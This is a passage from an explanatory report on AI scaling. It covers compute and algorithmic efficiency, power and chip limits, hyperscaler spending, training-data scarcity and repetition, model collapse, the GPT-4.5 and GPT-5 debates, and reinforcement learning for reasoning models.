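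*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examines where the savings came from. It compares an earlier estimate of 22,000 times over a decade with the total from individual innovations, which comes to about 3,360 times. Spread over ten years, the gap is narrower than it looks, at 2.7 times a year against 2.3. The composition of the total is more revealing:

- The move from LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, to transformers accounts for 72% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, which works out at about 350 times.
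- Rebalancing model size and data in the way that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended brought 3.7 times.
- Innovations that help equally at every scale brought 2.6 times between them.

Estimates of algorithmic progress disagree largely because the savings in computing power depend on scale. The advantage of transformers, for example, grows with the size of the training run. At 10^16 operations, a tiny run by current standards, a decade of algorithmic progress might reduce the computing power needed by a factor of only 20, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would bring over the same period. Researchers who test old and new methods on small models will therefore find modest progress, while those who extrapolate to the largest models will find a great deal, and both can be right.

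This gives the critics two reasonable points. The measured gains came mostly from two changes, neither newer than 2022, so a smooth yearly rate may give the false impression that gains arrive steadily. And if computing power stopped growing, developers would also lose some of the savings, because the best innovations save more computing power at larger scales. However, the estimates cover only pre-training and leave out any gains from later stages.

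Companies have also become more efficient at running trained models. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the underlying computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Power and chips

Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* concludes that training runs of about 2 × 10^29 operations will probably be possible by 2030. That is 400 times Grok 4's total, and it exceeds GPT-4's total by about as much as GPT-4's exceeded GPT-2's. Electric power would probably be the first constraint, followed by chip manufacturing capacity. Delays in passing data between chips would eventually cap runs on present designs at between 3 × 10^30 and 10^32 operations, though engineers might raise that cap by connecting the chips differently.

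Longterm Wiki reproduces a forecast by Epoch AI and EPRI, an electricity research institute, that the largest single training runs of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 gigawatts. When the forecast came out, Epoch AI put the entire capacity of AI data centres in the United States at about 5 gigawatts. Spreading a run over several sites reduces the strain on any one local grid, but it still requires building power plants and links between the sites.

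Data center construction has kept up with the demand for computing power so far. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. It rose from the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in September 2024 to 300,000 in June 2025.

Growth in chip production has slowed. Epoch AI reports that the computing power added worldwide each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause between two generations of Nvidia chips. Meanwhile, Epoch AI found that the computing power of shipments from Broadcom, which helps supply Google's chips, doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026.

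If chip supply grows 2.5 times a year, leading developers can increase their computing power faster than that only by taking a larger share of the supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that all the leading developers together probably used less than half. Suppose a developer with an eighth of the world's supply increases its computing power fivefold a year while the supply grows 2.5 times. Its share doubles every year, so after three years it needs every AI chip in the world. Unless chip production sped up, its computing power could then grow only 2.5 times a year, and under the scaling law, halving the loss would take nearly twice as long.

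This limit on supply is not part of the law itself, and it would slow progress without stopping it. Some shortages have already appeared. Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record investment was not buying enough computing power to meet demand.

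### Who pays

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft own much of the hardware. They spent over $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier and equal to 84% of their spending in all of 2024. Fitzgerald estimates that they plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in the full year.

Google, Meta and Amazon together have begun to spend more than they bring in. Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that their combined free cash flow, the money left after investment, fell from $36.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to minus $45.2 billion a year later. Microsoft's was still positive at $18.6 billion, which leaves the four together about $27 billion short. Investors reacted badly to the results, and the companies lost about $900 billion in market value. Business Standard's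 *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares and that Meta is considering raising $95 billion.

A company nearing its budget limit would look like this at first, but so would a profitable company borrowing to expand. Revenue from the new data centres was rising quickly. Business Standard reports that Google's cloud business grew 103% in a year and Amazon's grew 39%, and Google said it could not meet demand. In August, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The stock market's reaction in October weakens that conclusion a little, because it makes raising money by issuing shares more expensive.

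LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre owners could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, with a cash shortfall of about $163 billion. That would be about 60% more than the four companies plan to spend in 2026, though the bank may count more companies. If computing power per dollar also rises by a third, the capacity they buy would roughly double. That is slower than the recent growth of 2.5 times a year, but still very fast for an industry of this size.

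Growth slows over time in most industries. According to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*, it would be natural to expect revenue at companies this large to go from tripling each year to doubling, then to growing by 50%, then by 20% or 30%. So far, growth has not followed that path. In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI judges that investment, chips and energy can all stay on trend until 2030. It lists a change in investor sentiment, strict regulation and shortages of chips or power among the most credible reasons the trends might break.

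### What slower growth would delay

*Slowdown After 2028*, an essay posted online, argues that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029. Repeating the progress made in the roughly six years after ChatGPT's release would then take another 20 to 25 years. At a rate 3.5 times slower on a logarithmic scale, fivefold growth would become about 1.6-fold growth over the same period. The essay also predicts that natural text will run out at about the same time and that training in reasoning probably won't fill the gap. The 20-to-25-year estimate depends on these predictions as well as on the hardware.

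Whitfill and colleagues tried to calculate the delay. They used the time horizon, which is the length of the tasks that an AI model completes at a given success rate, measured by the time they take a skilled human. According to the research organisation METR, the horizon for software tasks at 50% success doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, which improves through experiments that also take computing power. If training and experiments keep their shares of the total, the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of computing power. If computing power then took twice as long to double, the horizon would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

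The historical data alone can't establish this, because any two quantities that grew exponentially would fit the same pattern. Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked within two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in computing power but share the same algorithms. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with computing power along nearly parallel straight lines, which explained about 91% of the variation within the families. The lines flattened somewhat at the top, partly because of how the largest Llama models shared their training text with the small ones. Correcting for this raised the share explained to 95%. The researchers did not consider the evidence decisive, because they had studied only two families and some curvature remained.

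They then applied the model to OpenAI's spending projections, in which computing power grows at close to its past rate until about 2028 and more slowly afterwards. AI systems would not complete month-long tasks half the time until 2033, compared with 2029 on the old trend. They would reach 80% reliability on those tasks seven years later than on the old trend. The delays are longer for more demanding milestones because more of the progress towards them has to happen after growth has slowed.

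The model leaves out research labour. If AI systems took over much of the work of improving algorithms, and a shortage of computing power for experiments did not limit them, progress could continue or even speed up while spending levelled off. But if the flattening at the top of the lines is real, each additional unit of computing power yields less progress than the model assumes, and the delays will be longer. Results from 2026 cannot confirm or refute the delay, because the projected slowdown begins only around 2028.

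## The supply of training text and the slowdown of 2024–25

Companies can buy more chips and build more power stations, but they can't obtain another internet's worth of human writing. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best amount of training text grows with the square root of computing power, so a developer whose computing power grows fivefold a year needs about 2.2 times as much text each year. The supply of web text grows by only about 3% a year, according to *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025). In late 2024, reports from inside the leading laboratories suggested that they were already short of training text.

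### How much text there is

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Epoch AI, compared the growing demand for text with the supply and predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. The 2024 revision moved the date to about 2028.

The revised estimate starts from Google's index of the web, which holds about 250 billion pages. An average page has 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes about 4 bytes. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, this gives about 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. The researchers then counted only the 10% to 40% of this text they judged good enough for training, and multiplied the result to allow for training on the same text several times. This gave an effective stock of about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion.

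In 2024 the largest known training sets held 10 to 15 trillion tokens, and training sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year. If that growth continued, a single training run would use the whole stock of text between 2026 and 2032 (an 80% interval). Such a run would take about 5 × 10^28 operations, a hundred times Grok 4's total. The runs of 2 × 10^29 operations that Epoch AI considers possible by 2030 would need about 800 trillion tokens by the same rule, so text could run short before electricity does. Text would run short sooner if developers trained smaller models on more text to save on running costs; with five times the usual text per adjustable number, the date moves to 2027.

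The forecast moved from 2024 to 2028 for two reasons. Other researchers had shown that carefully filtered web text could beat collections of books and papers, which made the stock of good text five times larger. They had also shown that models could train on the same text several times with little harm, which increased the effective supply by a further factor of 2 to 5. The 300 trillion tokens already include both adjustments, so treating ordinary filtering and repetition as ways around the limit would count them twice. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (Chai and Xiong, 2026) still cited the 2024 edition to explain why developers increasingly repeat text.

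Progress would continue after the forecast date, because developers could keep training larger models on the same text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this would improve models as much as increasing computing power up to a hundredfold would if text were unlimited, after which gains would level off.

Other supplies of human text are less promising. Social networks and messaging services each hold about a quadrillion tokens, but using them would violate people's privacy, and no single company controls them all. Even if a developer could get everything, it would delay running out of text by only about a year and a half. Ten million people typing all day could produce 70 trillion words a year, but paying them would cost hundreds of billions of dollars.

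### What a repeated token is worth

Researchers call each full pass through the training text an epoch. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained about 400 models to find out how quickly repeated text loses its value. A model with 8.7 billion adjustable numbers that read 44 billion tokens four times finished with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. The researchers fitted this formula to their results:

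D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the number of unique tokens, R is the number of passes after the first, and D′ is the amount of fresh text that would be equally useful. The constant R* came out at about 15. By this formula, four passes over a text are as useful as one pass over 3.7 times as much fresh text, and 16 passes are as useful as one pass over 10.5 times as much. The multiple never exceeds 16, however many passes are made.

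The formula assumes that an extra pass never does harm, but a model that sees the same text too often starts to memorize it instead of learning patterns that hold elsewhere. Chai and Xiong compared models trained on repeated text with models trained on fresh text. In about a quarter of the cases they could check, the repeated training left the model worse than a single pass over the same text would have done. A token's second pass was worth nearly as much as fresh text, between 87% and 102%. The average value of the repeats fell to half that of fresh text after a number of passes given by

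R_c ≈ 2.7 × (D/N)^0.24

where D is the total number of tokens read, counting repeats, and N is the number of adjustable numbers in the model. At 20 tokens per adjustable number, the usual balance, this is between five and six passes. At 300, it is about eleven.

Larger models can reuse the same text fewer times before their results worsen, which is troubling for a developer short of text. When Chai and Xiong kept the text fixed, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. With 500 million tokens of text, their fitted curves put the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes. Past that point, extra computing power made the result worse, however they divided it between a larger model and more passes.

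Some training text also helps models with subjects it doesn't cover. Muennighoff and colleagues found that adding Python code to ordinary text could help as much as doubling the amount of text, even on tests of natural language alone. They also found that filtering helped mainly with noisy collections.

### Spending computing power to save text

Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on computing power. With the standard method, a model with 1.4 billion adjustable numbers did worse than one with 600 million. The researchers fixed this with much stronger weight decay, which pulls the adjustable numbers towards zero during training and so discourages memorization. For the largest models, the best setting was over 30 times the usual one. Loss then fell steadily as the models grew, towards a projected limit of 3.43.

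Next they trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which lowered the projected limit to 3.27. They estimated that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the results of averaging larger models. Averaging many models takes more computation for every answer, but a single model trained to imitate a group of eight kept 83% of the benefit.

The point at which more computing power does harm therefore depends partly on the training method. Kim and colleagues went well beyond that point by changing their method, which Chai and Xiong had not done. However, 200 million tokens is about a millionth of the estimated stock of text. Kim and colleagues found the same kind of saving with somewhat more text, but nobody can be sure it extends to the largest models.

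Diffusion language models, which learn by filling in randomly hidden tokens instead of predicting the next one, seemed to reduce the need for fresh text even more. In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that repeated text remained almost as good as fresh text for up to 100 passes, and estimated R* at about 500.

Much of this advantage came from comparing diffusion models with ordinary models that used weak weight decay. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, repeated the comparison with 100 million tokens of text. With the usual weak weight decay, a diffusion model reached a loss of 3.60 and an ordinary model 3.88; with strong weight decay, they reached 3.48 and 3.42. The diffusion figure is an upper bound, so the two may be equally good. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super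 Data Learners?* (2025) attributes diffusion models' data efficiency mainly to hiding tokens during training, and also finds that ordinary models can match it. When Xu and colleagues hid random tokens while training an ordinary model, on top of strong weight decay, the gain was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much text.

### When models learn from their own writing

Language models can also write training text, in almost any quantity. Villalobos and colleagues cite a report that OpenAI's models were generating 100 billion words a day in 2024.

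The best-known objection to training on model-generated text is that it degrades the models, an effect called model collapse. Suppose an expression occurs once in a million human sentences, and a model writes 100,000 sentences to train its successor. The expression probably won't appear in them, in which case the successor can't learn it. Rare material disappears first, and over many generations the text becomes more uniform.

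Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues demonstrated this with a small language model in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained the model on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement for the whole dataset, trained the next model on the replacement, and repeated the process. The later models made more errors and produced text that the first one would never have written. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original articles in each round, performance fell only slightly.

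Developers have no reason to throw away their human text, so *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing the old data with adding to it. The language models were trained on simple children's stories, starting with a set written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that stood in for human text. When each model was trained only on the previous model's stories, the error rose from one generation to the next. When each generation's stories were added to all the earlier ones, the error stayed level or fell. The paper also proves that, for a simple linear model, adding data keeps the error below a fixed limit however many generations follow. The evidence is weaker for other kinds of data, because image generators still got worse when data was added, though much more slowly than when it was replaced.

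*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) appears to contradict this result. It argues mathematically that synthetic data mixed with real data still does harm unless the synthetic share shrinks to almost nothing, and that the harm is generally greater for larger models. But its illustration keeps the total amount of data fixed, so every synthetic example replaces a real one. A developer who has used up the real text can only add synthetic text or add nothing, so synthetic text can be worth adding even if it is worse than human writing. *Position* (2025), a paper on the meaning of "model collapse", adds that keeping a constant share of real data is enough to avoid collapse but has not been shown to be necessary.

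In the most practical test so far, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025), a team led by Meta trained over 1,000 models on up to 200 billion tokens each. Some of the text was web pages that another model had rephrased. Models given a large amount of data, one-third rephrased and two-thirds ordinary web text, reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than with web text alone. Models trained only on rephrased text did not get this speedup, and those trained only on machine-written textbooks did clearly worse.

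This saving may be smaller for leading developers. The comparison used unfiltered web text, so rephrasing may have done some of the cleaning that a good filter would do. Synthetic text also helped larger models less, and rephrasing needs human text. Synthetic data has worked more reliably in mathematics and programming, where software can reject wrong answers before training.

### Orion and the reports of November 2024

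The November 2024 reports concerned models far larger than any in these experiments. The Information, a technology news site, wrote about Orion, the model that OpenAI was preparing as its next big step after GPT-4. In May, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had told staff that he expected it to be significantly better than its predecessor. Reuters then spoke to Ilya Sutskever, who had helped to build AlexNet, co-founded OpenAI and left to start a rival company. Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* quotes both reports at length. The claims rested on very different kinds of evidence:

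| Claim | Who made it | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Orion improved on GPT-4 much less than GPT-4 had on GPT-3 | OpenAI employees, to The Information | unnamed sources |
| Orion might be no better than earlier models at coding | one OpenAI employee, to The Information | unnamed source |
| Several laboratories had delays and disappointing results | three people, to Reuters | unnamed sources |
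| Returns from scaling up pre-training had levelled off | Sutskever, as paraphrased by Reuters | named expert, no data |
| OpenAI's o1 scored higher when it reasoned for longer | OpenAI, in a published chart | company measurement, with no figures for computing power |
| A shortage of good text was to blame | OpenAI employees and researchers, to The Information | inference |

Sutskever's most quoted claim, that returns had levelled off, was Reuters' paraphrase. In his own words, the 2010s had been "the age of scaling" and "scaling the right thing matters more now than ever", so he was calling for something else to be scaled. Obsolete points out that his new company had much less money than its competitors and stood to gain if people believed that size no longer determined which company would succeed. In December he told the NeurIPS machine-learning conference that the field had reached "peak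 data".

The explanation in the last row fits poorly with the estimates of how much usable text exists. The largest known training set in 2024 held 15 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the 300 trillion that Villalobos and colleagues considered usable. Developers may still have run short of good text on particular subjects, or of text that they could legally obtain. OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* objects to claims like Sutskever's and notes that developers had built almost all of these models with data from the public web. Slow progress at a few companies doesn't show which input was missing, since a faulty training run or a poor choice of text could also have caused it.

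### How each side read the reports

Neither side disputed that something had slowed down. Marcus wrote in February 2025 that the previous three months had vindicated his 2022 essay. He argued that companies had spent hundreds of billions of dollars and still had no model worthy of the name GPT-5. He added that the new reasoning models had improved mainly at mathematics and coding, whereas GPT-4 had been better than GPT-3 at nearly everything. He also pointed to the price war among developers, which he thought was to be expected when several companies reach the same limit and none can pull ahead. The developers' need for a new technique also supported his view that larger language models would not be enough.

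Centre for Future Generations' *No, deep learning is (probably) not hitting a wall* accepted that gains from pre-training might be shrinking but treated pre-training as one stage of several. It compared the situation to the car industry fifteen years earlier, when improvements to combustion engines were slowing as the first hybrids and electric cars reached the market. Obsolete also saw a plateau only in pre-training. It expected abilities to keep improving, though more slowly than in the years since AlexNet, and warned that the new approach might be too expensive to use widely.

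Marcus and his opponents therefore disagreed less about the facts than about what the facts showed. The shift to reasoning models supports the claim that bigger models and more text alone won't produce human-like intelligence. But because reasoning models are still neural networks, the shift is evidence that deep learning is nearing a plateau only if they fail to keep up the earlier pace of progress.

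### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 and described it as its largest model yet. By OpenAI's own figures, it scored 36.7% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. GPT-4o, the company's existing general model, had scored 9.3%, and o3-mini, a much cheaper model trained to reason at length, had scored 87.3%. Larger-scale pre-training probably helped, but training models to reason was a far better use of OpenAI's money for this kind of problem.

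The release of GPT-4.5 confirmed part of the November reports, since many users found the improvement hard to notice. But it didn't show that the scaling law had failed. Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had since left, said GPT-4.5's pre-training used roughly ten times as much computing power as GPT-4's. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about 70 times as much as GPT-3. On a logarithmic scale, the increase from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 was about half as large as the previous one, so the law would predict a smaller improvement. Showing that the improvement fell short of the law's prediction would require the model's loss and training compute, neither of which OpenAI published.

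GPT-5 followed on 7 August 2025. Altman had compared using it to talking to an expert with a doctorate, and many people were disappointed. Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming". Some of the anger was about OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o, whose manner many users liked, and had little to do with GPT-5's ability. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

GPT-5's reception is even weaker evidence about pre-training. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 had used less training compute than GPT-4.5, so it did not test what greater scale could do. Because of the name, people expected another leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, but OpenAI had put much of its effort into reasoning. GPT-5 had a large lead in Sinha and colleagues' running-total test, for example, which is a better result than its reception would suggest.

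### Whether gains from pre-training resumed

When Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Oriol Vinyals, one of the leaders of the Gemini project, credited the improvement to better pre-training as well as better training afterwards. He wrote that the step up from Gemini 2.5 was as big as any the team had seen, with "no walls in sight".

Vinyals's statement is some evidence, because he could see results that outsiders can't, but it is also a company's account of its own product at launch. He gave no figures for loss, text or computing power, so nobody outside Google could check whether the gain came from greater scale, better text or a better design. Any of these would count against a plateau, but only the first would show that scaling up was still improving models as it had before. Sutskever's remarks in 2024 had the same weakness.

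The strong models of 2026 don't settle the question either. The score of a model such as GPT-6 Astra on a mathematics test reflects both pre-training and a great deal of further training. To separate their effects, a researcher would need to test successive models before the later stages of training and know how much text and computing power went into each model. Leading developers rarely disclose this. Villalobos and colleagues had to leave GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra out of their data because nobody had reported the size of the training sets.

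The experiments published in 2026 include such details, but only for small models. Chai and Xiong's largest model had 2 billion parameters and Xu and colleagues' had 1.4 billion, while Chinchilla, a 2022 model, had 70 billion. At that small size, fresh text still lowers the loss in the usual way, repeated text helps for a limited number of passes, and better training methods let models learn more from the same text. These results make a sudden halt in pre-training progress less likely, but they can't show how quickly pre-training is improving the largest models.

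## Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning after pre-training

When GPT-4.5 disappointed many of its users in February 2025, OpenAI already had another way to use more computing power to improve answers. In September 2024 it had released o1, a language model that writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. After pre-training, OpenAI had taught o1 to do this with reinforcement learning, the method behind the game records.

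### How the training loop works

In mathematics, the loop needs little more than a list of problems and their answers. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, describe a typical version:

1. The developers draw 48 problems from a set of about 53,000.
2. The model writes 16 separate attempts at each problem, with up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning followed by a solution. The attempts differ because the model picks each token partly at random.
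3. A program compares each final answer with the official one and marks it right or wrong.
4. The program subtracts the average mark of the 16 attempts from the mark of each one.
5. Back-propagation makes the tokens in above-average attempts slightly more likely and those in below-average attempts slightly less likely.
6. The updated model starts on the next 48 problems.

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 attempts are right. The average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every attempt gets zero, so the model learns only from problems it solves some of the time. Khatri and colleagues drop a problem for good once the model solves it at least 90% of the time.

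Nobody shows the model how to reason during this loop. If the model succeeds more often when it double-checks its arithmetic, double-checking becomes more common. But the program checks only the final answer, so it also rewards lucky guesses and bad reasoning that happens to reach the right number.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

GPT-4o solved about a tenth of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a high-school math competition. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each problem, and 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts.

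OpenAI kept its method secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar one in January 2025. DeepSeek trained a model called R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to a pre-trained model, without first showing it worked examples of good reasoning. By DeepSeek's figures, R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training, or to 86.7% when taking the most common answer across many attempts. The average attempt grew from about 500 tokens to about 9,000, because longer reasoning succeeded more often. The finished product, R1, also received some worked examples and further training. It scored 79.8%, about the same as o1.

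This stage used little computing power compared with pre-training. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 hours of graphics-processor time, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of the computing power used for its pre-training. Developers therefore had plenty of room to expand it. OpenAI used more than ten times as much computing power for reinforcement learning on o3 as on o1, and xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4.

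### Why longer reasoning buys accuracy

A network does a roughly fixed amount of calculation for each token it writes. If it has to give 347 × 86 without writing out any working, it must find the product in very few steps. If it can first write that 347 × 80 is 27,760 and 347 × 6 is 2,082, it only has to add the two results. Longer reasoning also lets it try an approach, find a contradiction and start again.

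Another way to use computing power is to make several attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability p will solve it at least once in k independent attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 10%, twenty attempts give an 88% chance of at least one right answer, but the user needs a way to identify it. Without one, the user can choose the most common answer. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time and always makes the same mistake otherwise. The most common answer in 25 attempts is then right about 85% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, this method lowers its accuracy to about 15%.

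Developers pay for pre-training once, but they pay for longer reasoning each time a model answers. Taking a vote over 64 attempts costs 64 times as much as making one attempt.

### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 hours of processor time measuring how the returns from this loop change as it grows. They fitted the share of problems solved, R, with an S-shaped curve:

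R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the computing power spent on reinforcement learning, and R₀ is the share solved at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the computing power at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) points out that people often confuse raising the ceiling with reaching it sooner. The formula has separate parameters for the two.

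The table uses invented values of 20% for R₀, 60% for A and 2,000 hours for C_mid. B is 2, close to the value for the researchers' best recipe.

| Processor time | Share of the total gain | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 20% | 28% |
| 2,000 hours | 50% | 40% |
| 4,000 hours | 80% | 52% |
| 8,000 hours | 94% | 58% |
| 16,000 hours | 98% | 59% |

Going from 2,000 to 4,000 hours adds 12 percentage points, whereas going from 8,000 to 16,000 adds less than 2. A developer who could predict the ceiling would stop early and change something.

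Early results predicted later ones. Khatri and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters for 100,000 GPU-hours and fitted a curve to the first 50,000. The rest of the run followed it closely. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours remained accurate up to 45,000. When they repeated a run three times, the ceiling varied by only about two percentage points. They could also use the curves to identify methods that led when compute was limited but would fall behind as it increased.

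However, these forecasts extend only two or three times beyond the data, a far narrower range than the scaling laws for pre-training cover. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-curve with a simpler law in which every doubling of computing power brings the same gain. Both fitted the data almost perfectly. In mathematics, both also made reliable forecasts up to twice the computing power, but they did less well in coding and planning. The S-curve's flat top usually appears only late in training, beyond what most researchers can afford, so they can't tell from most runs how near the ceiling is. The simpler law must fail eventually, since no model can solve more than 100% of the problems.

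The ceiling also applies only to one model, one training method and one set of problems. Khatri and colleagues raised it from 52% to 61% by calculating the final layer's output more precisely. Longer reasoning and larger batches both slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. After they combined many such improvements, though, undoing any single one barely changed the ceiling, so the gains don't simply add up. Model size mattered more. The larger model had a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller one using a sixth as much computing power for reinforcement learning.

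### Ord's case that returns are poor

In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Oxford philosopher Toby Ord used two kinds of evidence to argue that this stage would soon become too expensive to drive progress.

In theory, a model learns little from each attempt in reinforcement learning. A mark of right or wrong carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt. In pre-training, by contrast, each token of ordinary text carries nearly three bits on average at a loss of 2 nats per token, so 10,000 tokens carry about 29,000 bits. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information per unit of computing power as pre-training.

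The other evidence comes from OpenAI's charts for its reasoning models. Ord calculates that reinforcement learning typically needs 10,000 times more computing power to match the benefit of 100 times more at use time, or about twice as many factors of ten. Each jump from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more computing power for pre-training, and earlier estimates put the equivalent increase at use time at about 1,000 times. Ord therefore calculates that one such jump would take a millionfold increase in computing power for reinforcement learning.

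The computing power used for reinforcement learning could grow quickly at first because it started so low. If reinforcement learning uses 3.75% as much computing power as pre-training, developers can increase it about 27-fold before the two are equal. After that, it can grow only about as fast as total budgets. At fivefold growth a year, a hundredfold increase takes 2.9 years and a millionfold increase takes 8.6.

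One reply is that the theoretical argument doesn't explain the poor returns. If reinforcement learning always needed 10,000 times as much computing power as pre-training for the same result, its curve on a logarithmic scale would lie further to the right but rise just as steeply. The curve would be flatter only if efficiency fell as training went on. This probably happens to some extent, since R1-Zero's attempts became about 18 times longer while each still received a single mark.

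Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees that longer reasoning is often the cheaper way to do tasks that a model can already solve if it reasons for long enough. But it argues that the data on reinforcement learning are limited and that the method has probably become much more efficient since o1 and o3. It adds that the price of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly.

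Ord expected computing power to bring less progress than many people had assumed, and he expected more of that progress to come from longer reasoning. Over the next eleven months, the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4 rose from 13% to 98%, so progress in checkable mathematics continued. That doesn't refute his estimate of the returns to computing power, because developers have not published how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning, longer reasoning or better pre-training.

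### New abilities or better use of old ones

If reinforcement learning only makes a model better at using what it already knows, pre-training limits which problems it can solve. Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University tested this in 2025 by giving models without reinforcement learning many attempts at each problem. With enough attempts, these models solved more problems than the versions trained with reinforcement learning. In these experiments, reinforcement learning mainly made models produce their existing solutions more often, and the models lost some rare ones.

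Longer training may give a different result. Khatri and colleagues cite ProRL, a project that trained a small model for 16,000 hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks and reported solution strategies that the original model lacked. Epoch AI likewise holds that reinforcement learning lets models do some tasks that they could not do before with any amount of extra reasoning. Ord finds some improvement at a fixed answer length, but attributes most of the gain to the model's ability to use longer reasoning.

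The distinction matters less than it seems to on long tasks, because a model can gain the ability to complete one merely by becoming reliable at steps it could already do occasionally. Suppose a model gets a step right once in a thousand attempts, and training raises this to 90%. If the test is whether the model ever succeeds in many attempts, it has learned nothing new. But its chance of completing ten such steps in a row rises from 1 in 10^30, effectively zero, to 35%.

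### Successive S-curves

One reader replied to the "noob gains" essay that the field advances through a series of S-curves, with a new technique taking over as the old one levels off. Reinforcement learning fits this pattern. Larger pre-training runs brought models from GPT-1 to GPT-4. When even larger runs seemed to bring smaller gains, reinforcement learning was at the start of its own curve, and scaling it up tenfold was still affordable.

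In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, a larger model raised the ceiling of reinforcement learning, so developers who go back and pre-train a larger model can also get more out of reinforcement learning. Each of their S-curves covers one model and one recipe, so what looks like a single rise from reinforcement learning may consist of many small curves, as developers lengthen the reasoning, enlarge the model and add training problems.

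As a forecast, though, the idea is hard to test, because a believer can explain any slowdown as a gap between two curves. Nothing guarantees that the next technique will arrive on time, bring as much improvement as the last or help with the same range of tasks. Marcus raised the problem of range when he complained that reasoning models had improved mainly at mathematics and coding. To test the idea, somebody has to name the next technique and measure its returns.

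### Many agents at once

The leading candidate in late 2026 is to have many agents work together on one problem. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* describes how OpenAI now sometimes trains models alongside other agents, gives them messaging tools and encourages them to pursue shared goals. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in an 88-hour run. The same amount of work would have taken one agent about a hundred years. Two months later, specialists were still arguing over the proof, according to The Business Times' *Forget six fingers. AI’s bigger story is quantity*.

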